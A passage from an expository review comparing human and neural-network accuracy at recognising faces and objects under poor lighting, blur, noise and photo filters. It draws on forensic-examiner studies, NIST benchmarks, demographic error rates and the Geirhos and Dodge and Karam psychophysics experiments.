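Phillips, O'Toole and Narvekar (2008) came closer to measuring robustness in *Humans versus Algorithms*, which reviewed comparisons under both controlled and uncontrolled lighting. They found that human and machine accuracy was about equally stable across image sets of different quality, and that combining human and machine scores improved identification because people and algorithms made different kinds of error.

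### Forensic examiners and neural networks

Student performance is a low benchmark for claims about human ability. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) used a higher one by testing 57 forensic facial examiners, whose conclusions can serve as evidence in court, and 30 facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons to produce leads for the police. They also tested 13 super-recognisers, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces but no formal training. The controls were 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students.

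Everyone rated the same 20 pairs of roughly frontal faces from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The students worked through the pairs in one session. The others had three months, and the facial examiners and reviewers could use their own laboratories' measuring and editing tools. Earlier studies had allowed examiners 30 seconds at most, whereas a real case can take days or weeks.

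Four neural networks from 2015 to 2017 judged the same pairs. Each represented a face as a list of 320 to 4,096 numbers. None had trained on images from the collection used in the test. The table gives the AUC of each network and the median AUC of each human group.

| Group or network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Newer 2017 network | 0.96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| Older 2017 network | 0.85 |
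| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 2016 network | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| 2015 network | 0.68 |

In two years, the networks went from the level of a typical student to that of a typical forensic examiner, but the best network's lead over the examiners is slight. The test had 12 genuine and 8 mismatched pairs, which allow only 96 comparisons between a genuine pair and a mismatched one, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.93 amounts to about three comparisons. Some of the study's co-authors had helped develop the three newer networks, and their university was applying for a patent covering parts of the two from 2017.

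Individual scores varied widely around the medians. About 35% of the examiners were more accurate than the best network, but at least one examiner did worse than the median student. David White, a co-author, told UNSW (2018) that individual accuracy ranged from near chance to a perfect score, and called this a problem because courts often hear from only one examiner.

The absolute scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy because the researchers chose very hard pairs, using errors made by earlier students, earlier examiners and algorithms from the 2006 vendor test. Eight of the 20 pairs came from a set on which those algorithms had failed completely, giving every genuine pair a lower similarity score than every mismatched one. The photographs were taken indoors and outdoors and varied in expression and appearance as well as lighting, so the networks' progress cannot be attributed to better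 handling of light alone.

### Combining a person with an algorithm

Phillips and colleagues combined an examiner with a network by rescaling the network's score to the human range and averaging the two judgments. Suppose an examiner wrongly rates a mismatched pair above a genuine one, giving the genuine pair +1 and the mismatched pair +2, while the network gives them +2 and −1. The averages are +1.5 and +0.5, which puts the genuine pair first. Averaging helps like this only if the examiner and the network tend to make mistakes on different pairs.

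One examiner combined with the best network reached a median AUC of 1.0, which is better than two examiners combined. Adding the 2016 network or the older 2017 network to one examiner was about as good as adding a second examiner, but adding the 2015 network did not help. Groups of people also reached a median of 1.0, but only with four examiners or three super-recognisers. Ten students combined reached only 0.88. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people and machines have different strengths. This fits the earlier finding about their errors, although the experiment does not identify what each detects that the other misses.

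Confident mistakes are the most dangerous kind in court. Examiners gave +3, the most confident "same person" rating, to 0.9% of pairs showing different people, and −3, the most confident "different people" rating, to 1.8% of pairs showing the same person. Super-recognisers made about as few confident false matches, but more often gave −3 to two pictures of the same person. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners used the whole scale, whereas super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. Extreme answers carry more weight in a simple average, so a confident error is harder to correct with a partner's rating.

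### Familiar faces

The people in all these photographs were strangers to those who judged them. That is the right test for a border guard, but O'Toole and colleagues point out that it may not show human ability at its best. People recognise faces they know well despite changes of light and pose that make strangers harder to recognise.

A likely reason is that people have seen familiar faces many times in different light. Someone with only one photograph of a stranger cannot tell which dark areas are part of the face and which are caused by the lighting. O'Toole and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Burton, Jenkins, Hancock and White (2005), who aligned and averaged several photographs of one person. A recognition system performed better with the averages than with collections of separate photographs, and people also recognised the averages more accurately than the originals.

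The two-pixel faces used earlier to explain eigenfaces show how averaging can help. Person A's cheeks read 0.80 and 0.40 with the lamp on the left, and 0.40 and 0.80 with it on the right, so each cheek averages 0.60. Each of person B's cheeks averages 0.525. Averaging cancels the effect of the lamp's position, and the remaining difference comes from the skin. The cancellation is less complete for real faces, which have cast shadows and changing expressions. Still, many views of a face contain information that one view does not, whether or not the brain stores a literal average.

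Experiments that try to create familiarity have had mixed results. Moses, Edelman and Ullman's participants practised on a few individuals until they knew them well, and then made very few errors on upright faces in new light. In a much briefer attempt, described in *Human versus Machine Performance* (2006), O'Toole's team took pairs that had caused errors in the two-second test and showed 77 people one face from each pair five times before they judged the pairs. Accuracy rose a little, but the gain was not statistically significant. Five exposures may be too few, and improvement is hard to find on pairs chosen because people had failed on them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much experience a person needs, but a brief introduction to a face does not seem to be enough.

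### Bodies and surroundings

Outside a laboratory, people rarely have to recognize someone from the face alone. Build, hair, clothes and location can all help, especially when poor light hides the face. These cues are useful as long as they stay the same between meetings. Programs can benefit from such cues too, as Fisherfaces did from the outline of the head.

If a person sees the shoulders and an algorithm uses only the face, the person may do better for reasons unrelated to the face. The Person Identification Challenge Test, for example, uses difficult pairs of photographs that show the body as well as the face. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on it, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. Every group saw the whole picture, so these scores do not show how much the body contributed. Measuring that would require testing people on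 the same pairs with the face or the body covered.

Trained examiners may rely on different information. *Study: humans still trump machines on face recognition*, in Identity Week, reported an earlier experiment by White's team in which 27 examiners had either two or 30 seconds to judge each pair of faces. On the tests closest to their daily work, their error rate was about 7%, compared with about 15% for students. The team thought the examiners focused on fine details rather than the face as a whole. If so, blurring the images could remove much of their advantage.

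### What "intact" can mean for a face

People can usually recognize a friend or relative when the lighting changes, even if the pixels differ more than they would between photographs of two strangers. The common claim that lighting changes leave human recognition intact is therefore reasonable for familiar faces, but changing the direction of the light makes people less accurate at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. By 2006, some algorithms already did that task better than students.

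Phillips and O'Toole (2015), in *Evaluating automatic face recognition systems with human benchmarks*, also judged that machines had reached the human level for frontal pictures of unfamiliar faces, even across substantial changes of lighting. They saw the next challenge as matching people's accuracy with familiar faces. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues still listed changes of viewpoint, low-quality images and video as conditions under which people and machines needed further testing.

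## 2014 to 2026: neural networks for faces under poor light, blur and photo filters

The photographs that Phillips and colleagues gave to forensic examiners and networks varied in light, expression and appearance all at once. To find out which changes cause errors, other researchers altered one property of ordinary photographs at a time. Most of them tested only networks, so a fall in accuracy in those studies does not show that people would have done better.

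### How a network compares two faces

A face network turns a photograph into a list of numbers called a vector. Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, trained four networks on about 1.8 million photographs of 2,622 people. During training, a final layer gave each person a score. For testing, the researchers ignored that layer and used the vector of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers that fed into it. Because these numbers had to distinguish the 2,622 people, they also help to distinguish people the network has never seen.

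To compare two faces, a program calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program answers "same person" if the similarity is at least T, the threshold.

In the made-up example below, each vector has only three numbers, and the program compares three new photographs with a passport photograph whose vector is (3, 4, 0).

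| New photograph | Vector | Similarity | Answer at T = 0.80 | Answer at T = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, good light | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | same | same |
| Same person, underexposed | (1, 2, 2) | 0.73 | different | same |
| A lookalike, good light | (6, 2, 3) | 0.74 | different | same |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program rejects the underexposed photograph of the right person. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 makes it accept that photograph, but also the lookalike's. No threshold makes it accept both photographs of the right person and reject the lookalike's.

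Underexposure that halves a photo's pixel values can change both the length and the direction of the vector a network computes from it, because the network's layers add constants and turn negative results into zero. Only the change in direction affects cosine similarity, which ignores length.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities. A score of 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance that the faces match, and every developer uses its own scale. The document also explains that a system usually applies one fixed threshold to everyone, because it can't adapt to the person in the photograph.

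### Blur, noise and brightness

Karahan, Yıldırım and colleagues (2016), in *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?*, tested three networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs from the web. For each of 3,143 photographs, a network had to find another photograph of the same person in a set of 4,249, one per person. When the photographs were unaltered, GoogLeNet ranked the right person first 77% of the time, VGG-Face 70% and AlexNet 52%.

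Grm and colleagues also used LFW but tested verification, in which a network judges whether two photographs show the same person. They used 6,000 pairs, half of them matching, and altered only one photograph in each pair. Guessing gives 50% on this task and about 0.02% on Karahan and colleagues' task, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

| Alteration | Karahan and colleagues | Grm and colleagues |
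|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | σ of 1 to 5: steep fall | σ of 2 to 20: steep fall |
| Gaussian noise | σ of 10 to 50: below 6% at the strongest level | σ of 20 to 200: large fall |
| Pixel values multiplied to darken | down to 0.2 times: small fall | not tested |
| Pixel values multiplied to brighten | up to 2 times: clear fall | 1.5 to 9 times: large fall |
| Pixel values moved towards middle grey | not tested | still well above 90% with over 60% of the contrast removed |
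| File compression | not tested | little change except at the lowest quality |

Karahan and colleagues give an example in which VGG-Face scored the similarity of two photographs of the same person at 0.79 without noise. The score fell to 0.62 with noise of σ = 20, 0.43 at σ = 30 and 0.22 at σ = 50, on a scale of pixel values from 0 to 255. They write that the human eye can still easily recognise the person at the strongest noise level. This is plausible for the picture they print, but neither study measured human accuracy.

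The networks probably failed on blurred faces because they relied on fine detail. The compression results support this. At the lowest quality, the file format replaces each eight-by-eight block of pixels with a single colour, which destroys fine detail much as blur does. At that quality, the four networks did about as well as with a blur of σ = 5.

The results for brightness appear contradictory because the studies altered the pixels in different ways. Karahan and colleagues multiplied every pixel value by the same number, which changes exposure, although they call it a change of contrast. Their images range from about 2.3 stops underexposed to one stop overexposed. Grm and colleagues changed contrast in the usual sense, by moving every pixel towards middle grey.

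Darkening by multiplication and lowering the contrast both keep the pattern of lighter and darker areas, apart from rounding. Brightening overexposes the lightest areas and erases the differences within them. Grm and colleagues attribute the errors to this loss, which also explains why the networks in the earlier study coped better with darkening than with brightening.

Karahan and colleagues remark that the networks were surprisingly resilient to darkening compared with the human eye, which has difficulty with dark pictures. If a proper test confirmed this, the networks would be more robust to darkening than people are. However, the difference might shrink if people could turn up the screen brightness.

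Their darkened images are also easier to recognize than real photographs taken in dim light. Multiplying the pixel values of a clean photograph by 0.2 reduces the signal and the noise equally, but a camera in a dark room collects less light, so the noise is larger relative to the signal. Since noise was among the most damaging alterations in both studies, success on artificially darkened images is weak evidence of success at night.

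VGG-Face tolerated noise better than GoogLeNet in both studies. In the 2016 study, the two networks were trained on different photographs, which could have caused the difference. Grm and colleagues trained all their networks on the same photographs and still found it, so the training photographs cannot be the whole explanation.

### Colour changes and objects drawn on the face

Photo filters often change colours, and the networks in both studies handled these changes well. Karahan and colleagues shifted the colour balance by up to 30%, and accuracy fell only slightly. When they raised the red, green and blue values separately, red and green affected accuracy most, which they attribute to the colour of skin. Extra blue made almost no difference to VGG-Face.

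Grm and colleagues tested four networks on pairs of photographs in which one or both were in greyscale. Three showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but AlexNet lost more. Although the networks had trained only on colour photographs, they evidently took most of their information about identity from patterns of light and dark.

Some selfie filters also draw objects on the face, and Karahan and colleagues tested simple versions of this. The table gives the share of photographs for which each network ranked the right person first.

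| Altered area | VGG-Face | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 51.8% | 77.1% |
| Black shape over the mouth | 37.0% | 22.0% | 54.7% |
| Everything below the nose black | 41.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
| Black shape over the nose | 20.7% | 20.3% | 35.6% |
| Dark ellipses over the eyes, like sunglasses | 25.9% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| Dark rectangle over the eyes and eyebrows | 6.3% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

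Covering the eyebrows as well as the eyes reduced accuracy far more than sunglasses did. A deep shadow under a hat brim might cause a similar problem, although a shadow usually leaves some detail visible. The results are less informative about commercial filters that smooth the skin or reshape the nose and jaw, which neither study included.

### Testing algorithms like people in a laboratory

In *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) borrowed their method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that changes a stimulus in small steps and measures the response. They tested five algorithms. VGG-Face, FaceNet and OpenFace are deep networks, the fourth was a small network with three layers, and the fifth, OpenBR, used features that people had designed by hand. The procedure had three steps:

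1. Each algorithm compared 1,000 LFW photographs with one another, and the researchers removed any people whom it confused. Later errors would then come from the alteration.
2. They applied an alteration at 200 strengths, with smaller steps close to the original. They did this for nine alterations, including blur, brightness, contrast, sharpness and four kinds of noise.
3. The algorithm compared the altered copies with the unaltered photographs, and they recorded how often a person's similarity score still reached the threshold.

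Matching a photograph with an altered copy of itself is easier than matching two different photographs, which Karahan's and Grm's networks had to do. The advantage of using a copy is that pose, expression and age stay the same, so only the alteration can cause a failure.

VGG-Face was the most robust of the five. OpenBR beat several of the deep networks in most of the experiments, despite their training on hundreds of thousands of faces. Such networks easily outperform OpenBR on standard collections of photographs.

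FaceNet and OpenFace are independent versions of a method that Google published in 2015. FaceNet's developers reported 99.2% accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs, compared with 92.9% for OpenFace, yet FaceNet failed at milder alterations than OpenFace did in almost all the experiments. Richard Webster and colleagues think the most likely reason is that FaceNet's training set left out difficult pictures, such as silhouettes and partly hidden faces. The two versions also differ in architecture and how they align faces, and nobody retrained them to separate these causes.

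This study also tested fourteen people, who saw a face for 50 milliseconds, followed by half a second of coloured noise, and then chose the most similar of three faces. They did very well on the photographs but struggled with computer-generated faces, which looked more alike. Their accuracy appeared to decline under blur and falling contrast much as the algorithms' did.

The comparison is rough. People had to choose one of three faces, while an algorithm could fail by giving the right face a score just below the threshold, even if every other face scored lower. On the other hand, an algorithm does not have to remember a face it saw for a twentieth of a second. Each person answered only three times at each strength, which makes 42 answers in all. If 70% of these were correct, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, so small differences between people and algorithms would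 not show up.

### Photographs that are poor to begin with

Artificial alterations don't reproduce many of the flaws in real photographs. Zhang (2023), in *A Study on the Impact of Face Image Quality on Face Recognition*, used software to sort the photographs in two collections by quality. Low-quality photographs were dark, or showed a face that was turned far to the side or partly covered, while high-quality ones were sharp, well lit and frontal.

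Four networks from the 2010s then matched lower-quality photographs with good ones. The results describe that generation of networks. The table gives each network's reported accuracy on LFW, then the share of genuine pairs it accepted in IJB-A, a harder collection, when it accepted 0.1% of mismatched pairs.

| Network | LFW accuracy | Middle quality against high | Low quality against high |
|---|---|---|---|
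| FaceNet | 99.6% | 33.0% | 10.0% |
| Light CNN | 99.3% | 80.8% | 40.2% |
| CenterLoss | 99.3% | 69.2% | 31.3% |
| VGGFace | 99.0% | 67.5% | 36.7% |

Low quality roughly halved the acceptance rate of the better networks and cut FaceNet's by more than two thirds. FaceNet had the highest LFW score but the worst results here, much as Richard Webster and colleagues had found, so a high LFW score is weak evidence of robustness. The table does not show how much of the loss came from light, because the low-quality group mixes dark pictures with turned and covered faces.

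Zhang also asked 20 people to judge 400 of the low-quality pairs, with no time limit. Their majority vote was correct for 84% of the pairs from IJB-A and 57% of those from the other collection, FaceScrub. VGGFace scored 0%. Zhang concludes that people still clearly outperform networks and that claims of superhuman face recognition are too optimistic.

The conclusion does not follow from this test, because Zhang had picked only pairs that VGGFace got wrong. This guaranteed VGGFace a score of 0%, whereas random guessing would have scored about 50%. The experiment did not include pairs that VGGFace got right and people might have got wrong. Funke and colleagues identified a less extreme form of the same problem in the experiment with cropped photographs.

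On FaceScrub, the majority of human participants recognised only 28% of the genuine pairs but correctly rejected 86% of the mismatched ones, so people mostly answered "different" when the picture was very poor. The 13 participants with no background in image analysis scored 49.5%, no better than guessing. Three people with long experience of judging image quality scored 74.5%, but three people are too few to show that experience made the difference.

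Earlier human results on LFW itself were much higher. Zhang cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which people scored 99.2% on the original photographs and 97.5% when they saw only a tight crop of the face. They still scored 94.3% when the face was hidden and only its surroundings were visible. Human accuracy on photographs from the web therefore depends partly on hair, clothes and background, which is why Zhang used cropped faces.

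### What official tests show now

NIST tests new commercial and research algorithms continuously. Many of its results concern searches, in which a program compares one photograph with a whole database. A search is harder than verification because every person in the database is another chance for a false match. In a police investigation, the program lists the most similar people and an officer reviews them. Automatic gates also use searches, but nobody reviews their answers, so they need a high threshold.

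These tests compare algorithms with one another and show how often they now fail. No people judged the same photographs, so the results don't show whether people would do better.

NIST (2020) reported that algorithms had become increasingly tolerant of poor lighting and other image quality problems, and attributed the gains to neural networks. It based this explanation on conversations with developers rather than on an experiment, but later figures leave little doubt about the progress. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* (2025) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% when searching police portraits of 12 million people.

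According to the same article, an algorithm from the company Keyless searched 1.6 million good portraits for people photographed by webcam, and ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches. Ten other algorithms did better. NIST describes such webcam pictures as medium quality, with faults in exposure, cropping and head position.

Both algorithms missed about seven people in 10,000, but that does not mean picture quality no longer matters. The webcam search covered a much smaller database and had no threshold, so it counted as a success whenever the right person came first, however low the score. An automatic gate would reject some of those people for low scores. Still, both algorithms did far better than the networks in Zhang's table, whose failures on low-quality faces should not be taken as typical of current systems.

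Another NIST test shows that many of the remaining errors come from the worst photographs. It assessed software that scores the quality of face photographs before matching. According to Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment*, the threshold for the matching programs was set so that they missed 1% of genuine pairs. When the 1% of photographs scored lowest by one of the best quality-scoring programs were discarded, the miss rate fell to 0.59%.

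Suppose there were 100,000 genuine pairs, and 1,000 of them included a discarded photograph. There would be 1,000 misses before the discard and about 584 among the remaining 99,000 pairs afterwards. About 416 of the 1,000 discarded pairs would therefore be misses, a failure rate of roughly 42%, compared with 0.59% for the rest. "Lowest quality" covers more than lighting, but a system that can detect these photographs can ask the person to pose again.

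An operator cannot tell from a single quality score what to correct. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) tested programs that check for specific defects, such as a turned head or an uneven background, and found that all of them had some success.

The strongest official evidence concerns people who face a camera and cooperate. NIST's 2018 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits, 3.2 million webcam pictures and 2.5 million pictures by press and amateur photographers, but only 90,000 faces from surveillance-style video. Error rates from portraits and webcams do not necessarily hold for footage of a dark street filmed from above.

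The leading algorithms in NIST's verification test were largely the same in March 2026 as in January, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The exception was a new algorithm from the company ROC, which had the fourth-lowest rate of missed matches on police portraits and the fifth-lowest on border photographs. It dropped to 14th when one of the two photographs showed the head turned by at least 45 degrees. The ranks do not show how much its error rate rose.

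### Exposure and skin tone

A camera setting that works for one person can produce a poor photograph of another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underexposure of dark skin and overexposure of fair skin among the causes of missed matches, in which a system fails to link two photographs of the same person.

The formula for pixel values shows why. Suppose one person's skin reflects 10% of the light and another's reflects 40%, and one side of each face gets half as much light as the other side. The table gives the pixel values for both sides of each face, on the 0 to 255 scale that most image files use.

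| Exposure | Skin reflecting 10% | Skin reflecting 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 and 13 | 102 and 51 |
| Two stops under | 6 and 3 | 26 and 13 |
| Two stops over | 102 and 51 | 255 (the maximum) and 204 |

With too little light, the two sides of the darker face differ by only three steps, which sensor noise can easily hide. Too much light turns the bright side of the lighter face flat white. Real cameras store dark areas in finer steps than this simple scale, which reduces but does not remove the first problem.

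NIST measures missed matches by comparing medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks with good reference portraits, and reports the results by region of birth. The comparison does not vary the exposure, so it cannot show how much of a difference between regions comes from the camera and how much from the algorithm. Separating the two would require photographs of the same people at several exposures.

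Better light would not remove the differences between groups in false matches, where a system links two different people. According to NIST, these occur even in pristine pictures, mainly because some faces are anatomically similar. An algorithm may also separate a group's faces poorly if its training set contained too few of them. One algorithm in NIST's search test had a false match rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

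The make-up of the database explains only a small part of this difference in false match rates. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives more chances for a false match, but nowhere near 200 times as many. It held fewer West African women than Eastern European women, yet the rate for West African women was higher. The search photographs were well exposed, though those in the database were of medium quality.

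### From a search result to an arrest

Poor images and false matches become dangerous when police treat a search result as an identification. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests connected with mistaken face recognition had been documented in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. This count can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran.

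One of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant. Police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

A dim or blurred picture can contribute to such a mistake by lowering the real suspect's similarity score below a stranger's. An investigative search with no threshold also returns candidates when the suspect is not in the database, even if the picture is good. But the search only produces a list, and a person must decide to detain someone on it. In Woodruff's case, officers could have seen a reason to rule her out in the footage without using face recognition.

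## 2016 to 2018: people and neural networks classify the same degraded objects

By 2015, networks seemed to have overtaken people at labelling objects in ordinary photographs. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang and colleagues combined six networks and reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 5.1% for a person. Both are top-5 error rates, meaning the network or person picks five of the 1,000 labels and fails only if the right one is not among them.

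The human error rate of 5.1% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which Olga Russakovsky and colleagues describe the yearly contest built on this collection. It is the result of one person, who practised on other ImageNet photographs and then labelled 1,500 test photographs, with 13 example pictures next to each label. A second person had an error rate of 12.0%. With 1,500 photographs, the standard error of the first person's result is about 0.6 percentage points, so a lead of 0.16 points could easily be luck.

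The test also rewarded knowledge that most people lack. The two main sources of human error were confusing similar species or breeds and not knowing that a suitable label existed. The networks had trouble with different pictures, missing 38% of the photographs labelled "spotlight". He and colleagues note that people would not have difficulty with some of the images the networks got wrong, especially where the answer depended on understanding the scene. They also warn that their result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general. The test did not measure robustness either, because it used unaltered photographs.

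### Ten breeds of dog under blur and noise

In 2016, Dodge and Karam found that blur and noise reduced networks' accuracy more than other alterations did, but they did not test people. In 2017, they gave people and networks the same task of telling ten breeds of dog apart.

Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people online. Each person first viewed 250 unaltered photographs, 25 of each breed, and then classified 50 new ones. One person got 8% right, about chance level, and Dodge and Karam dropped those data. The others averaged 92.9%. The main test used 200 more photographs, half with Gaussian blur (σ from 2 to 10 pixels) and half with Gaussian noise (σ from 40 to 200 on the usual scale of 0 to 255). They chose such strong noise because people in a trial run still did well at 100.

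The networks were VGG-16, Inception version 3 and ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and connections that skip over some of them. All three were already trained on ImageNet, and Dodge and Karam replaced the last layer of each with one that classified pictures into the ten breeds. They also made fine-tuned versions by training the networks further on a mixture of clean and altered pictures.

People and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs, but people did much better on blurred and noisy ones. Fine-tuning raised the networks' accuracy, though it stayed well below people's. As the blur or noise grew stronger, people lost accuracy faster with blur, and the networks lost it faster with noise.

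The scoring method probably helped people. Each photograph appeared first at its strongest alteration. If the answer was right, Dodge and Karam counted it as right at all the weaker levels too. If it was wrong, the photograph came back later in a milder form. This kept people from recognising a degraded picture because they had already seen it clearly, but it also gave them up to five chances to guess. A person who guessed at random each time would be right 10% of the time at the strongest level but would get credit for 41% at the weakest (1 − 0.9⁵). A network that always gave the same breed would stay at 10% throughout, and the networks without fine-tuning tended to give only one or two answers to strongly altered pictures. The fine-tuned networks did this less, so the scoring method is a weaker explanation for why they still did worse than people.

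People could also take as long as they liked over each dog picture. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, removed that advantage by showing each picture for only 100 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement. Eight people in a laboratory sorted pictures into eight easy categories, including flamingos, leopards and elephants. They got 99.3% of the clean pictures right.

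People again did far better on altered pictures than networks trained only on clean ones. This time, fine-tuned networks came close to people on all but the strongest alterations. The shorter viewing time may not be why the gap shrank, because the categories were also much easier. Dodge and Karam suggest that simple colour information might be enough to recognise some of them. A flamingo, for example, is still pink when blurred. Also, the small cross shown after each picture does little to stop the brain from processing what it has just seen.

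### A procedure for fair comparison

Geirhos and colleagues controlled this more tightly. Their 2017 study tested four kinds of alteration, and the 2018 study extended the work to twelve experiments. For a person, each trial took 2.2 seconds:

1. A small square appeared in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds, to direct the person's gaze.
2. A photograph replaced it for 200 milliseconds.
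3. A pattern of random noise covered the same area for another 200 milliseconds. Like most natural photographs, it was strongest at low spatial frequencies.
4. Sixteen icons appeared for 1.5 seconds, one for each category, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. The person clicked on one and guessed if unsure. The last click counted.

People sat in a dark room with their chin on a rest, 123 centimetres from the screen. A typical session had 1,280 trials and lasted 47 minutes without breaks. Nobody saw the same photograph twice in an experiment, so they could not answer from memory of an earlier trial.

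In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ignored network labels outside the 16 categories and added up the probabilities within each category. If a network gave 0.15 to "German shepherd", 0.15 to "collie" and 0.20 to "tabby cat", its answer would be "dog", with a total of 0.30. The 2017 study used the single most probable label, so the answer would have been "cat".

The table gives the reason for each main choice and the side it may favour.

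| Choice | Reason | Side it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 everyday categories | People naturally say "dog", not the breed | People, compared with a test on all 1,000 labels |
| 200 milliseconds of viewing, then noise | The networks pass information forwards only, while the brain also sends signals back, which takes time | Networks, because people normally look for longer |
| A forced choice | Networks always give an answer | Networks slightly, because people sometimes ran out of time |
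| Photographs from ImageNet | It has enough pictures in every category | Networks, which had learned from the same photographs |
| No training on altered pictures | The aim was to test alterations that were new to the networks | People, if they had met similar alterations in daily life |

The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already been trained on the unaltered originals with the correct labels. This makes their high scores on the unaltered pictures less impressive and their failures on the altered versions more striking.

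Dodge and Karam objected to the last choice in the table, testing networks without fine-tuning. They thought it gave people an unfair advantage, because people may have seen blurred and noisy pictures before. On the other hand, Geirhos and colleagues note that people might have scored higher if each block of trials had used a single distortion strength instead of mixing strengths in random order.

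### Twelve alterations

The 2018 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues used 82,880 human trials and three networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Most experiments had five or six participants, all students, and one of the researchers took part in most of the experiments. There were enough trials to measure these people's accuracy well, but too few participants to show much about how people differ from one another.

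| Alteration | What it does | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour | About equal |
| Opponent colours | Replaces each colour with its opposite at the same brightness | About equal |
| Low contrast | Moves every pixel towards middle grey | People slightly better |
| Power equalisation | Gives each spatial frequency its average strength across all the test pictures | People slightly better |
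| Phase noise | Treats the picture as a sum of waves and shifts each by a random amount | People slightly better |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random number to each pixel | People clearly better |
| Low-pass filter | Blurs the picture | People clearly better |
| High-pass filter | Keeps only fine detail and edges | People clearly better |
| Rotation | Turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | People clearly better |
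| Eidolon (three versions) | Displaces parts of the picture, to imitate how things look in the corner of the eye | People clearly better |

These results are for networks published between 2014 and 2016. Models trained on far larger collections of web images later did much better under the same procedure.

The 2017 study, which used slightly different networks, gives exact figures for uniform noise. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and a noise width of 0.1 means each pixel changed by a random amount between −0.1 and +0.1. Before adding noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30%, so the scores without noise are lower than they would be for ordinary photographs.

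| | No noise | Noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

Without noise, VGG-16 was about nine percentage points more accurate than people, but with noise it was about 31 points less accurate. People got 45.6% right at a noise width of 0.35. The networks fell to about the same accuracy at widths of 0.10 for VGG-16, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.06 for AlexNet. By this measure, people tolerated noise roughly four to six times as strong.

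People also did much better than the networks on the eidolon pictures. In one version, at medium strength, people scored 75.3% and the three networks averaged 38.3%. Hardly anyone can have practised on such pictures, so earlier experience with them is unlikely to explain the gap.

Removing colour affected people and networks more similarly than the significance tests in the 2017 study suggest. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points for AlexNet, 3.8 for VGG-16 and 2.9 for GoogLeNet, all statistically significant drops. People's accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points, which was not significant. But one of the three people lost 3.9 points, more than VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. That drop was not significant because each person contributed far fewer trials than a network did, so the difference in significance does not show that people relied less on colour than those two networks.

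In the 2017 study, part of the networks' apparent weakness at low contrast came from image compression. The researchers first saved the pictures in JPEG format, which discards some information to save space. When they repeated the experiment with PNG files, which lose almost nothing, average accuracy rose by 8.8 points for VGG-16, 3.3 for GoogLeNet, 1.6 for AlexNet and 2.7 for people. VGG-16 then did better than people at contrasts of 1% and 3%. The file format made no noteworthy difference to the networks' results for colour, noise or eidolons.

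### The same answer again and again

People and networks also made different mistakes. When people could hardly see what was in a picture, they spread their guesses over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. In 2018, ResNet-152 also answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong uniform noise, but answered "dog" and "bird" most often for pictures with phase noise.

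Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to category i. If all 16 categories are equally common, H is 4 bits. If an observer alternates between two answers, it is 1 bit, and if the answer never changes, it is 0. People stayed near 4 bits. AlexNet's 92.3% for "bottle" implies an entropy of at most about 0.7 bits, however it divided its other answers.

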